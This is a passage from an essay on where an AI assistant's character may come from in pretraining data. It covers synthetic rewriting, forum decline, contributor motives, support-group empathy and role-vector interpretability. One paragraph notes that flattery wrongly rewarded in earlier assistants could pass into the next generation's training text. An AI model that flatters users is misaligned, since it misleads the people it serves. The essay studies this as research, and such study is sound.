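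If the rewritten text expresses any character, it is most likely that of the assistant that produced it, Mistral NeMo, which had already been through post-training when Su and colleagues used it. They deleted stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:", so a new model is trained on the assistant's prose without the most obvious sign of its origin. But an answer about flossing reveals very little about its writer's character, so this kind of text probably dilutes the evidence about helpers' motives more than it biases it.

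Some synthetic text deals with moral questions. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA took multiple-choice questions about moral situations, built from two existing datasets, had a large Qwen model write out the reasoning behind the answers, and used the result in pretraining. A model trained on this text learns about right and wrong partly from another assistant's reasoning, so that assistant's character could matter much more here than in a factual quiz.

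### The supply of new volunteer text

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, now receives few new ones. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* compares the July 2026 total with the record of 207,204 in March 2014. The July total is 0.7% of the record. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports 3,862 new questions in December 2025, 78% fewer than a year earlier.

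The AI assistants built into programmers' tools, to which Techzine attributes the fall, can't be the whole explanation, because the number of questions peaked more than eight years before ChatGPT appeared. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* also treats the long decline as separate from the later arrival of generative AI. But there is good evidence that chatbots made the decline steeper. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study by Sharma and Li of 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. After ChatGPT's launch, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,700 a month, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700 a month. Programmers seem to have moved their routine questions to ChatGPT while still using the forum for unusual ones.

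The decline of volunteer forums affects what future models can learn about helpers. Beginners now take routine questions to an assistant in private, whereas they used to post them on public pages where a stranger would explain something simple, sometimes for the hundredth time. Stack Overflow is only one site, though, and programmers took up AI tools early. A support group for people who can't sleep might have lost far fewer members.

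AI systems are writing more of what crawlers find. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detector over English pages from Common Crawl for the Pew Research Center. In a sample of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. More than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release did. The detector makes mistakes, and it flagged about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT existed, but the later rise is much larger. In samples from 2026, it flagged about 10% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and around 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

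The firm Graphite's estimate is higher than that of Bestvater and colleagues. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports Graphite's estimate that about half of new online articles are written mainly by AI, a share that has barely changed since early 2025. Graphite counted only articles and lists of at least 100 words, which are easy to produce in bulk, whereas Bestvater and colleagues sampled pages of every kind. Neither study measured how much of the AI text was advice.

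This accidental contamination has so far been a smaller influence than deliberate rewriting. Ettinger and colleagues used crawls up to the end of 2024, and Pew's detector flagged only 4.7% of .com pages in the second half of that year. Most of the 104 crawls they combined were older. By contrast, the developers of Nemotron-CC had models write about 30% of its tokens.

### Restrictions and licences

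Site owners can also keep volunteers' text out of a corpus. Many use robots.txt, a file that lists the pages they want crawlers to skip. Compliance is voluntary, but Ettinger and colleagues followed these files when they used their own crawler to collect academic PDFs and scientific pages, and they didn't bypass paywalls. A developer who does the same loses every thread on a forum whose owner disallows crawling, including threads where volunteers gave sincere help.

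Some site owners sell access instead. In 2024 Reddit and Stack Overflow each signed agreements giving Google and OpenAI access to their users' posts, and Reddit began to block crawlers whose operators had no such agreement. Wikipedia's editors publish under a licence that lets anyone who gives credit reuse their text, as long as any adapted version is shared on the same terms.

Together, restrictions and licences could leave developers who publish their data with less and less new forum text, while the richest companies could buy as much as they liked and say little about how they used it. The open mixes may therefore understate how much closed models learn from volunteers. However, a company that licenses a forum such as Reddit might still change the text before training on it, for example by turning it into multiple-choice questions.

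### Learning from earlier assistants

All of this weakens the optimistic argument as a claim about volunteers. The resemblance version depends on who writes the text that looks like an assistant's dialogue, and machine-written questions and answers closely resemble that dialogue. In the earlier invented example, the helper genres supplied 100 of the 149 passages that looked this way. If a developer adds 300 machine-written questions with answers, the helper genres' share falls from about two-thirds to 22%. Volunteers then supply a minority of the evidence about what a helper is like, even though they are as sincere as before.

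A new model's prior may then depend increasingly on how earlier assistants behaved. If those assistants had good characters and their writing showed it, this could be reassuring, and perhaps better than relying on a mixture of plumbers and salesmen. But it wouldn't be independent evidence that assistants care, because the argument assumes that post-training had already worked on the previous generation. Any habit that graders had rewarded by mistake, such as flattery, could also pass into the next corpus, where it would look like an ordinary feature of helpful people.

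A forum that stops growing can still have millions of human-written answers in its archive, however, and some researchers continue to train on them directly. *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (2026) uses Reddit and Stack Exchange as two of five sources for its small experimental models, and each source has an equal share for the first fifth of training. Purely synthetic text also isn't a good substitute for human text. When Niklaus and colleagues trained a model only on machine-written tutorials, it averaged 12.3 on their tests, compared with 14.3 when half of the text was original web pages. The original pages were especially useful for everyday common sense. But the best results came from mixtures that were 60% to 80% synthetic, so a developer who followed the test scores would keep human text as a minority of the training mixture.

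Developers also repeat the human pages they value most. Ettinger and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring web pages in each topic and used up to seven copies of the highest-scoring ones. A clear forum answer from 2012 could therefore count seven times as much as an average page. Rewriting similarly repeats content, since the best pages in Nemotron-CC can appear in the original and in five machine-written versions.

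The classifier affects which old answers are repeated most. Ettinger and colleagues trained theirs on the same two collections as the DCLM filter, plus more assistant dialogues, including a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They also greatly increased the share of science and software in the web text. The most repeated answers are therefore likely to come from volunteers who explained technical subjects and already sounded rather like an assistant.

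Repetition can't produce answers to questions that nobody had asked yet. A programming tool released in 2026 may have almost no public threads in which one person helps another use it. A model can still draw on how people explained older tools, but most of the examples that name the new one may come from its makers' documentation and from other assistants.

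## Why people answer questions, edit wikis and write tutorials

Old forum answers stay in training data long after the people who wrote them stop posting, so their motives still matter. The optimistic argument assumes that most people who help strangers online want the strangers to succeed. Researchers have tested this by asking contributors about their motives and by watching how they behave when a reward is within reach or disappears. People may flatter themselves in a survey, and their behaviour usually shows only how much one particular reward matters to them.

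### What contributors say

In *How Open Source Software Works*, Lakhani and von Hippel (2003) asked why people gave free technical support to other users of Apache, a program that runs websites. They divided the helpers' work into tasks and found that 98% of the effort taught the helpers something useful to themselves. Most of this effort went into reading other people's questions and answers. People who run web servers have good reason to read about other users' problems, because they may soon have the same ones. Once they have read a question they can answer, replying takes only a few more minutes.

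This explains why he was on the forum better than it explains why he replied. He learns little by typing out what he already knows, and of everything he does there, only the reply can end up in a training corpus. The finding is compatible with ordinary goodwill, provided that replying takes little effort.

Reputation seems to matter more among professionals. Wasko and Faraj (2005), in *Why Should I Share?*, studied an online network run for a legal association, using a survey and records of what members posted. Members contributed when they thought it improved their professional reputation, when they had experience to share, and when they had many ties to others in the network. Whether they expected help in return made no difference. This is evidence that status plays a part, but not that the helpers are pretending to care, since a lawyer can notice that good answers impress her colleagues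 and still write them because a colleague is stuck. *Knowledge-sharing intention in professional virtual communities* surveyed 177 members who posted in three other professional communities. Those who enjoyed helping others had a more favourable attitude to sharing knowledge.

The most detailed figures come from Wikipedia. For *What Motivates Wikipedians?* (2007), Nov emailed a random sample of 370 editors from a public list and received 151 usable replies, 140 of them from men. The editors rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with statements about eight motives. They reported contributing an average of 8.27 hours a week.

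| Motive | Example of what it covers | Mean rating | Correlation with hours |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fun | Editing is enjoyable | 6.10 | 0.32 |
| Ideology | Information should be free | 5.59 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Values | Helping others is important | 3.96 | 0.18 |
| Understanding | Editing gives a new perspective | 3.92 | 0.30 |
| Enhancement | Editing makes the editor feel needed | 2.97 | 0.31 |
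| Protective | Editing eases loneliness | 1.97 | 0.31 |
| Career | Editing brings useful business contacts | 1.67 | 0.19 |
| Social | Friends want the editor to take part | 1.51 | 0.03 (not significant) |

"Values" is the closest of these to sincere help, and its average is almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale. Few editors seem to have been trying to impress employers or friends, but most weren't motivated mainly by their readers' welfare either. The editor who corrected the railway bridge's opening year, for example, may have done it out of an interest in railways.

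Ideology ranked second but didn't predict how much people edited. Nov had controlled for the wish to give respectable answers, and suggests instead that people with strong opinions may not act on them, or that these editors also give time to other free projects. The correlation between Values and editing is small but positive. With only 151 respondents, its 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.33, which includes the correlations for fun and for feeling needed. The survey therefore can't show which of these motives correlates most strongly with editing.

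A corpus gives more weight to people who write more, so the average motive behind the text can differ from the average among editors. If text is proportional to hours, then

average across text = average across editors + r × SD of motive × (SD of hours / mean hours)

where r is the correlation in the table and SD is the standard deviation. Nov doesn't report how much hours varied. If the last ratio were 1, Values would rise from 3.96 to 4.2 and Understanding from 3.92 to 4.4. Fun would still be far ahead of both, at about 6.5.

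*Voluntary Engagement in an Open Web-based Encyclopedia*, another survey of Wikipedia contributors, gives slightly more support to the optimistic view. The hours people gave depended particularly on how willing they were to give up other uses of their time, and on whether they found the work varied, significant and free of supervision. Contributors also mentioned motives that show concern for readers in general, though not for any particular one. The researchers describe these motives as generativity, which roughly means wanting to leave something useful for people who come later.

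*The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (Hoernle, Kehne et al., 2020) reports a survey of 70 Stack Overflow members, who were each paid $10, about why they took part in the site. Members could choose several reasons. The most common was increasing their own knowledge, at 87%, and 69% wanted to contribute to the community. Half wanted a higher reputation score, and 24% wanted badges. The answers were probably fairly candid, since so many people admitted to selfish reasons. But "contribute to the community" could mean caring about the beginner who asked or about the quality of the site, and the survey doesn't distinguish between the two.

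### What happens when a reward ends

Stack Overflow used to run a careers site where employers could look up members' CVs alongside their answers, so members who wanted a better job had a reason to answer well. In *What Makes Geeks Tick?*, Xu, Nian and Cabral (2020) compared members' activity before and after they found a new job. Activity that could raise their reputation fell by 23.7%, compared with 7.4% for other activity.

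People who have just started a job have less time for everything, so the study needs a comparison. A 2014 draft explains the design using answers, which earn points when other members vote for them, and edits to other people's posts, which don't. If lack of time were the whole explanation, both should have fallen by about the same proportion. The difference between the two falls, 16.3 percentage points in the published version, therefore estimates how much of the reputation-earning activity depended on the job hunt. The draft attributes edits purely to altruism, which is too generous, since some people edit because mistakes bother them. The comparison still works if employers took no interest in edits.

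The draft also found that the number of answers and the number of votes they received rose and fell almost together, so the average answer was about as popular after the job change as before it. The answers that people wrote partly to impress employers were apparently no worse than the rest. That was good for the people asking, but it gives a model little evidence for telling these motives apart.

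### Working towards a badge

Members of Stack Overflow can also earn badges, which appear beside their names. Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013), in *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, modelled how this might influence someone who already has a preferred mix of activities, including everything they do away from the site. At each step,

utility = value of badges held + θ × expected later utility − cost of leaving the preferred mix

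where θ is the probability that the person stays on the site for another step. Leaving the preferred mix is worthwhile only if it brings a badge closer. The model therefore predicts that people will work harder as they approach a badge and return to their old habits once they have it.

Anderson and colleagues studied how badges affected behavior on Stack Overflow, using the site's records from July 2008 to December 2010. They looked at two badges, one for casting 600 votes on questions and another for casting 300 votes on questions or answers. Voting increased substantially in the days before people won a badge, then almost immediately fell back to near its earlier level. The number of answers people wrote stayed about the same. The badges affected voting, but the results are no evidence that members answered questions to get them.

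Some of the apparent increase in voting may be an illusion. The vote that earns a badge is more likely to fall on a day when someone votes a lot. Suppose a woman casts 5 votes on half of her days and 15 on the other half, without caring about badges. She averages 10 votes a day, but she is three times as likely to reach her 600th vote on a busy day as on a quiet one. For a distant badge, Hoernle and colleagues prove that the expected number of votes on the day she wins it approaches

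mean + variance / mean = 10 + 25 / 10 = 12.5

They call this phantom steering. To separate it from real effort, they modelled 6,916 people who won the 600-vote badge between 2017 and 2019, allowing the badge's effect to vary from person to person. They chose voting because it earns no reputation points, which might have confused the results. About 42% showed no response to the badge and kept voting at the same rate for the five weeks after they won it. Another 21% responded strongly. At their peak they cast about 15 more votes a day than they would have otherwise, and they almost stopped after winning the badge. The remaining 37% fitted neither pattern well.

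The strong responders' voting resembles performed help, because it was useful to others and nearly stopped once it had earned them the badge. Anderson and colleagues missed this collapse because they averaged over everyone. The motives of the people who kept voting are harder to interpret. They evidently didn't need the badge, but people can also vote steadily out of habit or because they like judging others' work.

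These members were also unusually keen. They made up 0.18% of Stack Overflow voters but cast 38% of the votes. If answers are even half as concentrated, a model learns what helpers are like mostly from a few prolific people, whose motives may differ from those of someone who answers only one question.

### Gaming and awards

Rewards can also change what people contribute. Anderson and colleagues found that members' votes on questions were significantly more positive before they won the 600-vote badge than afterwards. Members in a hurry to reach 600 may look less carefully for faults. This makes their votes a less reliable guide to good questions, even though each vote looks like a sign of appreciation.

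Some Stack Overflow members cheat to gain reputation points. Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021), in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, read 1,697 posts about suspected manipulation and identified four kinds, including rings of accounts that repeatedly vote for each other. They then wrote programs to find suspicious accounts. Stack Overflow had already taken points away from roughly 60–80% of the accounts these programs flagged. This is good evidence that gaming happens, but it doesn't measure how common gaming is, because the programs were designed to pick out suspicious accounts. Someone who fakes votes for an answer may also have answered the question correctly.

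Researchers have tested recognition more cleanly on Wikipedia by giving awards at random. In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (2017), Gallus gave symbolic awards to new editors of the German-language Wikipedia. The share who stayed active in the following month was about 20% higher than among similar newcomers who received nothing, and the effect persisted for a year. This means about one in six of the recipients who stayed (20 of every 120) did so because of the award.

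Career ambitions can hardly explain this, since the editors who received awards used pseudonyms and had only just joined the community. A desire for status might, but a newcomer could also take an award as a sign that somebody had found her edits useful, which would encourage a sincere helper at least as much as a vain one. Invitations can appeal to self-interest more directly. In *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods*, Chen, Farzan and colleagues invited academic economists to improve Wikipedia articles, and the economists were more interested when the invitation mentioned that an article was likely to cite their own work.

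### Helping for more than one reason

It would be a mistake to count everyone who responds to a reward as a performed helper. Suppose people answer a question whenever

care for the asker + reward > cost in time

and the cost is 5. Three members of a forum differ as follows, in invented units:

| Member | Care | Reward | Answers with the reward? | Answers without it? |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
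| Ben | 4 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Carl | 0 | 6 | Yes | No |

Ana enjoys her reputation points, but she would have answered anyway. Carl is a performed helper. Ben stops helping at the same moment as Carl, but he is sincere, because he wanted the asker to succeed all along. He didn't want it enough to give up his evening, so his concern falls short of genuine care.

When a reward ends, the fall in activity therefore includes both Carl's answers and Ben's, so it is an upper limit on the help that came from people who cared only about that reward. For the people who changed jobs, the limit is about 16% of their reputation-earning activity. This limit is approximate because, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, a person with a new job may already be thinking about the next one. On the other hand, people with CVs on a careers site were probably more ambitious than most members of Stack Overflow, let alone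 members of a forum about boilers.

The limit also applies to only one reward at a time. If Carl values admiration at 6 as well as the prospect of a job, he will keep answering after he is hired and look just like Ana. The 84% that didn't depend on the job hunt may therefore include plenty of help given for status, so an optimist can't treat it as a measure of kindness.

An average fall of a sixth could also mean that one member in six stopped answering completely, or that all of them answered a sixth less often. In the first case, some were probably like Carl. In the second, everyone had some reason to answer besides the job. People responded unevenly to badges, which is a reason not to assume that everyone behaves like the average.

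The Assistant might inherit mixed motives from the people whose writing the model learned from. A model that learned from people like Ana would simulate someone who likes approval but helps without it. A model that learned from people like Ben would simulate someone whose good will is real but runs out. That character would be less dangerous than Carl, but still a poor one to trust with a long and thankless task.

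### Tutorials and the people who pay for them

Tutorials need separate treatment because many of their writers are running a business. A volunteer who explains how to restring a guitar may only want to help other players. Another writer may earn advertising money from each visit, whether or not the tutorial helps the visitor. A third may use affiliate links, which pay a commission when a reader follows one to a shop and buys something. This writer needs readers to trust him, so he has a reason to explain things well, but he also has a reason not to tell them when their old strings only need cleaning.

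The best measurements of this kind of writing concern product reviews. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) tracked the results of 7,392 searches for reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Most of the results used affiliate marketing, although only a small portion of the product reviews on the web did. Pages with more affiliate links tended to have simpler text. Large affiliate spam campaigns succeeded on all three search engines, and the researchers found that harmless content and spam were becoming harder to tell apart.

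People who judge the web by their search results will therefore think it is more commercial than it is. A crawler doesn't rank pages to answer a search, so the lower figure for the web as a whole is the better guide to a training corpus. This supports the optimistic view. But evidence about reviews may not apply to tutorials, and affiliate links are only one way to profit from a tutorial. A company that makes guitar strings can publish a guide without them and still hope to sell strings.

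Even a modest share of commercial tutorials would matter. Tutorials made up 3.6% of the cleaned crawl that Wettig and colleagues sorted, and question-and-answer forums 0.8%. If people writing mainly for traffic or sales produced more than 22% of the tutorial text, there would be more of their text than of all the forum text. The threshold would be 18% after the FineWeb-Edu filter and 51% after the DCLM filter, which keeps far more forum text.

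Quality filters may remove some of the worst commercial tutorials, if their text is as simple as that of the affiliate reviews. The clear, accurate guides that remain may be sincere, even if their writers hope to sell something. A guitar teacher who advertises lessons below her tutorial might, like Ana, have written it even if it brought her no students. Affiliate links show how a writer gets paid, so counting them can't establish whether she would keep writing if the payments stopped. A study of tutorial writers before and after they lost their commissions would be much more informative.

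### Comparing the three genres

Wikis appear to be the most sincere of the three genres, and tutorials the least. The editors Nov surveyed rated career and social motives very low, and editors can seldom use a wiki article to sell anything. Question-and-answer forums are in between, since reputation and the hope of a job explain some of the help there but probably not most of it. Tutorial writers vary the most, from volunteers who want nothing in return to businesses that publish whatever attracts buyers.

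This order depends on counting people as sincere if they have no ulterior motive. If sincerity also requires wanting another person to be better off, forums might come first. Wiki editors work mainly because they enjoy it and believe information should be free, and many may resemble the man who was still bothered by a wrong answer after the student had solved her problem. A forum member at least replies to a particular person and learns from that person's next post whether the advice worked. None of these researchers asked forum members and wiki editors the same questions about how much it mattered to them that someone else was better off.

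Wiki articles are the least commercially motivated genre, but their style is so neutral that they are also among the least revealing to a model about their writers' motives. A model may therefore learn more about motives from forums, where it learns that people who help often want some credit for it.

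## Whether support groups and mentoring threads show care for the person

Support groups and mentoring threads are the most likely places in web text to find someone who cares more about the person they are helping than about answering a question. Members of peer-support forums usually write under pseudonyms, and most threads begin with someone describing how they feel.

In an invented thread, a man who has slept badly since his divorce writes at three in the morning that he is making mistakes at work. One member tells him to stay strong. A woman who has been through the same thing asks whether he has trouble falling asleep or wakes too early. He says he wakes at four and that Sundays are the worst, because his children go back to their mother. She suggests a fixed bedtime and tells him what she did with her own Sundays. Another member thinks he should see a doctor first, and the woman agrees.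 Two weeks later, after the thread has gone quiet, she asks how Sunday went. He has forgotten about the bedtime and gone to stay with his brother, where he sleeps well, and she is delighted.

The man who corrected the spreadsheet formula was still bothered after the student no longer needed the formula. This woman doesn't mind that her advice wasn't used, because she wanted the man she was advising to sleep.

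Mentoring threads also follow one person over time, but the aim is to teach a skill. If a beginner's work suddenly got worse, a retired machinist mentoring her might ask whether something had happened to the lathe or to her.

### Coding empathy

In *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) had eight trained coders read 10,143 replies by supporters, 7,062 from TalkLife, a peer-support network, and 3,081 from mental health forums on Reddit. The coders rated three kinds of empathic response in each reply as absent, weak or strong. The table gives the percentage of replies in which each kind was strong.

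| Kind of response | Example of a strong one | TalkLife | Reddit |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Emotional reaction: expressing warmth or concern | "I feel really sad for you" | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Interpretation: showing an understanding of the person's feelings | "This must be terrifying" | 19.1 | 42.9 |
| Exploration: asking about feelings the person hasn't mentioned | "Are you feeling alone right now?" | 16.4 | 12.2 |

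Strong expressions of warmth were rare. Strong interpretations were much more common, especially on Reddit, partly because describing one's own similar experience counts as a strong interpretation. Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier on these ratings and applied it to 235,000 TalkLife exchanges. With each kind of response scored from 0 to 2, the average total was 1.09 out of 6.

A low empathy score doesn't necessarily mean the writer cared little. A reply that only gives advice scores zero, even if its author spent an hour on it. The score also depends on skill. When researchers gave three people feedback on their draft replies, the average score rose from 0.8 to 3.0. The feedback presumably taught them what to write rather than making them care much more, so empathic wording is easy to produce once someone knows how.

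Supporters' emotional reactions also fell by 36% over three years, while their interpretations and explorations barely changed. Since they were still trying to understand people about as much as before, they may have just stopped saying how sad they felt, though some may have lost good will.

Later studies use different measures, so they can't show whether supporters have become more empathic. *He gets to be the fun parent* (2026) examined Reddit threads by burnt-out mothers. Of the comments about struggles with a partner, 81% offered emotional support, 58% offered information and 5% offered neither. *‘In my experience …’* (Lindroos Cermakova, Semino and colleagues, 2025) examined two British mental health forums and coded 263 posts that responded to someone "sharing your experience". Nearly all thanked the person, about half expressed sympathy and 69% added something about the writer's own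 life, but only 11% asked for more details.

These questions may be the best evidence of care in a short reply. On TalkLife, people seeking help gave 45% more likes to replies with strong emotional reactions or interpretations than to replies without them. Replies with strong explorations, which ask such questions, got 44% fewer likes but 47% more replies. Someone who mainly wanted likes would do better to express sympathy than to ask a question.

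Suppose, with invented numbers, that supporters who care ask a specific question in 24% of their replies, and those who want likes do so in 8%. A question then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds of sincerity from 2:1 to 6:1. The difference between the groups would be smaller if some people crave replies more than likes. If the two groups use a warm phrase in 40% and 50% of their replies, the phrase lowers the odds from 2:1 to 1.6:1. Researchers still use the coding scheme, but *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) kept only emotional reactions and interpretations when it had a language model code Reddit comments.

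### Repaying help and benefiting from it

Most people join a support group to get help rather than give it. Glossop, Lindroos Čermáková and colleagues surveyed 791 users of seven British forums for *Who uses mental health support forums, and why?* (2026). On their first visit, 69% wanted help for themselves and 29% wanted to help other members. Some of the 20 people they interviewed had come for help and stayed to give it. One, who now felt more stable, said that reaching out to strangers "makes me feel less useless".

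Members of other groups give similar reasons. In *Using Online Support Communities for Tourette Syndrome and Tic Disorders*, people describe wanting to give back to communities that had helped them, and *Barriers and facilitators to implementation of peer support after miscarriage* reports the same wish to "pay it forward". The new member who receives the help did nothing to earn it, so this is different from trading favours. But the wish to give back may be closer to a sense of duty than to affection for that person.

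The benefit these helpers describe matches Frank Riessman's helper-therapy principle. He proposed in 1965 that people who help others with a problem they share often get better themselves, sometimes more than those they help. Helping may improve their opinion of themselves, for example, or distract them from their own troubles. *Bursts of Activity* (2020) found some support for this on TalkLife. Users who were doing well differed from those who weren't mainly in the amount of longer, more thoughtful support they gave others.

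A randomised trial had less encouraging results. *Standard versus prosocial online support groups for distressed breast cancer survivors* (Lepore, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2011) sets out a plan to compare an ordinary online group with one that gave women extra opportunities to help others. Women in the second group gave more support but ended up with more depression and anxiety than those in the first. The researchers suggested they might have hidden their own distress to avoid upsetting the others. If so, they were protecting other people to the detriment of their own mental health, which is closer to genuine care than to therapy.

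The promise of a benefit can also motivate people to help. Liu, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Helper Therapy to Support User Engagement*, analysed a text-messaging programme that invited 3,817 people, many of them in severe distress, to write a supportive message to someone with depression. The programme randomly assigned people to be told that "helping others can help you", to be told that they might help in ways professionals couldn't, or to be given no reason. The selfish reason drew replies from 4.6 percentage points more people than the unselfish one. It also drew slightly more replies than giving no reason, but that difference could be due to chance.

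The two reasons made no significant difference to how many emotional words people used. This fits the objection that help that takes little effort doesn't show why someone gave it. However, about one in five people wrote a message whichever reason they saw, so most of the writers in each group would probably have written anyway. The comparison could easily have missed a difference between those who wrote for themselves and those who wrote for someone else.

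### Whether the benefit makes help less sincere

A helper who feels better afterwards can still be sincere. The woman in the sleep thread is happy because the man is sleeping, and she would hardly be happy if she didn't care whether he slept. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that helping is particularly good for helpers when the other person receives it well. In such cases the benefit may depend on the helper already caring.

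The case is different if she enjoys being needed. She would then have mixed feelings about his brother's spare room, and might encourage him to keep posting about his problems after he had recovered. If she cared only about being needed, she would be a performed helper. The two motives lead her to write different things only once he is better.

Another possibility is that she enjoys seeing people recover. Psychologists call this the empathy-joy hypothesis and offer it as an alternative to the view that people help out of concern for the other person. Someone who helps for this enjoyment might lose interest if the man never posted again, or if he posted every week that nothing had changed. *Exploring motivations of peer supporters for caregivers of patients with hematological malignancies* found that volunteers' motivation depended partly on whether the people they supported gave them any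 feedback. This doesn't show that the volunteers were insincere, since it is discouraging not to know whether one is helping, but genuine care would have to last through some periods without feedback.

Career motives are probably weaker on forums than in organised volunteering, because people who comfort strangers under a pseudonym can't easily put it on a CV. *Characteristics, motivations and experiences of volunteer befrienders for people with mental illness* lists "looks good on my CV" among volunteers' reasons, along with giving something back.

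### Deception and harm

Some healthy people in support groups pretend to be ill. *Munchausen by Internet* (Pulman and Taylor, 2012) reviews cases of people who did this, often for attention, and sometimes invented friends and relatives to support the story. Nobody knows how common this is. The deceiver is usually the one asking for help, so the members who respond may be sincere, and their replies are still examples of care. When a group discovers the deception, its members may stop trusting each other, and some groups break up. A model could learn a lot from their discussions of what happened, which attach a motive to posts that had looked genuine.

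Returning often to a thread doesn't prove that someone is sincere, because a person who fakes an illness for months may return more regularly than anyone else there.

People can also pretend to care in order to exploit someone vulnerable. Pulman and Taylor describe a case from 1983 in which a male psychologist posed online as a disabled woman to win people's trust and intimacy. *Losing One's Story* (2023) notes that pseudonyms make it easier to talk about painful experiences on Reddit, but can loosen people's restraint and expose those seeking support to harm. An offer to continue in private doesn't help distinguish a predator from a friend. Lindroos Cermakova and colleagues give an example of a supportive offer in which the writer invites the other person to send a direct message or an email. If the conversation later became exploitative, it would probably do so where a web crawler couldn't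 collect it.

Other groups do harm without deceiving anyone. Pulman and Taylor describe communities that encourage people with eating disorders to stay ill, and members of some other groups encourage self-harm. Members of these groups may be loyal to each other and sincerely want each other to feel accepted. This is a more serious problem for the optimistic argument than deception, because an Assistant that inherited their sincerity could still support a distressed user in something dangerous. Peers can also encourage recovery. In *Young Australian Women's Views on Peer Support for Self-Harm*, participants describe how helping others strengthened their own resolve, and one describes friends who held each other accountable for getting better.

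Lindroos Cermakova and colleagues found no clear cases of harmful advice in the posts they examined, but moderators may have deleted some. A model trained on a well-moderated forum may therefore learn from a kinder group of people than actually posted there.

Stock phrases such as "Been there" and "I know how you feel" are a much milder problem. They give a model almost no evidence about whether the writer cares, because they may come from someone who means them but is too tired to write more, or from someone who posts them under everything.

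### Mentoring by a crowd

The best evidence about mentoring comes from fan fiction sites, where amateurs write stories about existing characters and readers review them chapter by chapter. Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2015) spent nine months observing these communities and interviewing writers. In *Thousands of Positive Reviews*, they proposed that writers learn through "distributed mentoring", in which many people each give a little guidance. The same person may be an expert on grammar and a beginner at plot.

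*Reviews Matter* (2018) describes an earlier analysis of 4,500 reviews. About 47% commented on specific parts of the text, 35% were positive but shallow, and 28% encouraged the writer to post more; a review could fall into more than one category. Someone who asks for the next chapter may want the writer to succeed or may just want to know what happens. Someone who offers detailed criticism may likewise care mostly about the story, as the student devoted to *Ulysses* did.

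Much of this mentoring therefore consists of brief contributions from many readers rather than sustained help from one patient mentor. But the reviews remain public, and *More Than Peer Production* (2016) finds that this makes sustained exchanges and relationships possible. A reader who criticises a writer's dialogue in chapter two and notices in chapter nine that it has improved is following the writer's progress as well as the plot.

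### What long threads can teach a model

A technical answer can usually be judged without considering the asker's feelings, for example by whether the boiler holds its pressure. In the sleep thread, success depends on how the man is doing. To predict the woman's next post, a model has to track his mood, what he has tried, and what he would find hard to hear. It also has to predict that she will drop her suggestion when he no longer needs it. Few answers about spreadsheets would teach a model to make these predictions.

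Long threads also keep one person's posts together, so they can show the same member giving advice, accepting a correction and coming back two weeks later. Disagreements help distinguish care from a wish to be admired, because someone who wants admiration has more to lose by admitting that another member is right.

When people on the two British forums gave advice from their own experience, they most often advised seeking help, which made up 39% of all the advice coded. This also suggests care, because a supporter who wanted to be needed would have a reason not to send people elsewhere. But moderators wrote some of the posts, and the researchers couldn't tell which, so some of this advice may reflect a forum's policy.

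Threads as revealing as the invented one may be uncommon. *Patterns of Patient and Caregiver Mutual Support Connections* (Levonian et al., 2020) found that when one author in an online health community first contacted another, the second returned the contact within a year in only 12% of pairs. *Aligning with Lived Experience* (Chandra, Kim et al., 2026) cites a finding that almost 35% of posts on Reddit's health forums get no answer. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026) raises the possibility that people with slow, undramatic difficulties get fewer replies than people near a crisis. If so, a model could more easily learn that helpers respond to emergencies than that they notice quiet unhappiness. Support groups also probably make up less than 1% of crawled text.

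Chandra and colleagues also tested what models learn from such replies. They trained three small models on about 3,100 Reddit posts, each paired with one reply that GPT-4.1 had assembled from members' comments. Before training, the models mostly suggested ways to calm down or to see the problem differently, whatever the problem was. Afterwards their advice depended more on the problem, and the two general-purpose models recommended more practical steps. For one of those two, the share of suggestions that matched what members had recommended in similar threads rose from 32% to 50%.

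The assistants had evidently learned something about how people with the same trouble help each other. But each assembled reply combined several members' posts as if one person had written them, so it would not have distinguished a woman who came back after two weeks from a man who posted once. A developer who wants a model to learn why people help would do better to keep the thread as its members wrote it.

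## Which human characters the Assistant resembles inside the model

If an assistant takes its character from people who help strangers online, its internal activity in ordinary use might resemble its activity when it plays such people. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues compared the Assistant with hundreds of characters in three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The closest matches were mostly professionals.

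### Comparing the Assistant with 275 characters

Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles with help from Claude Sonnet 4, ranging from editors and tutors to ghosts and leviathans. They used five system prompts for each role and asked 240 questions with each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Different characters should answer these questions differently. One, for example, asked how they view people who take credit for others' work. The researchers also collected 1,200 answers from each model acting as itself. A separate model judged whether the answers were in character, and the researchers discarded those that weren't.

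As a model writes, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged a middle layer's activations over the answers the model gave in that role to get a "role vector". They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which these vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles.

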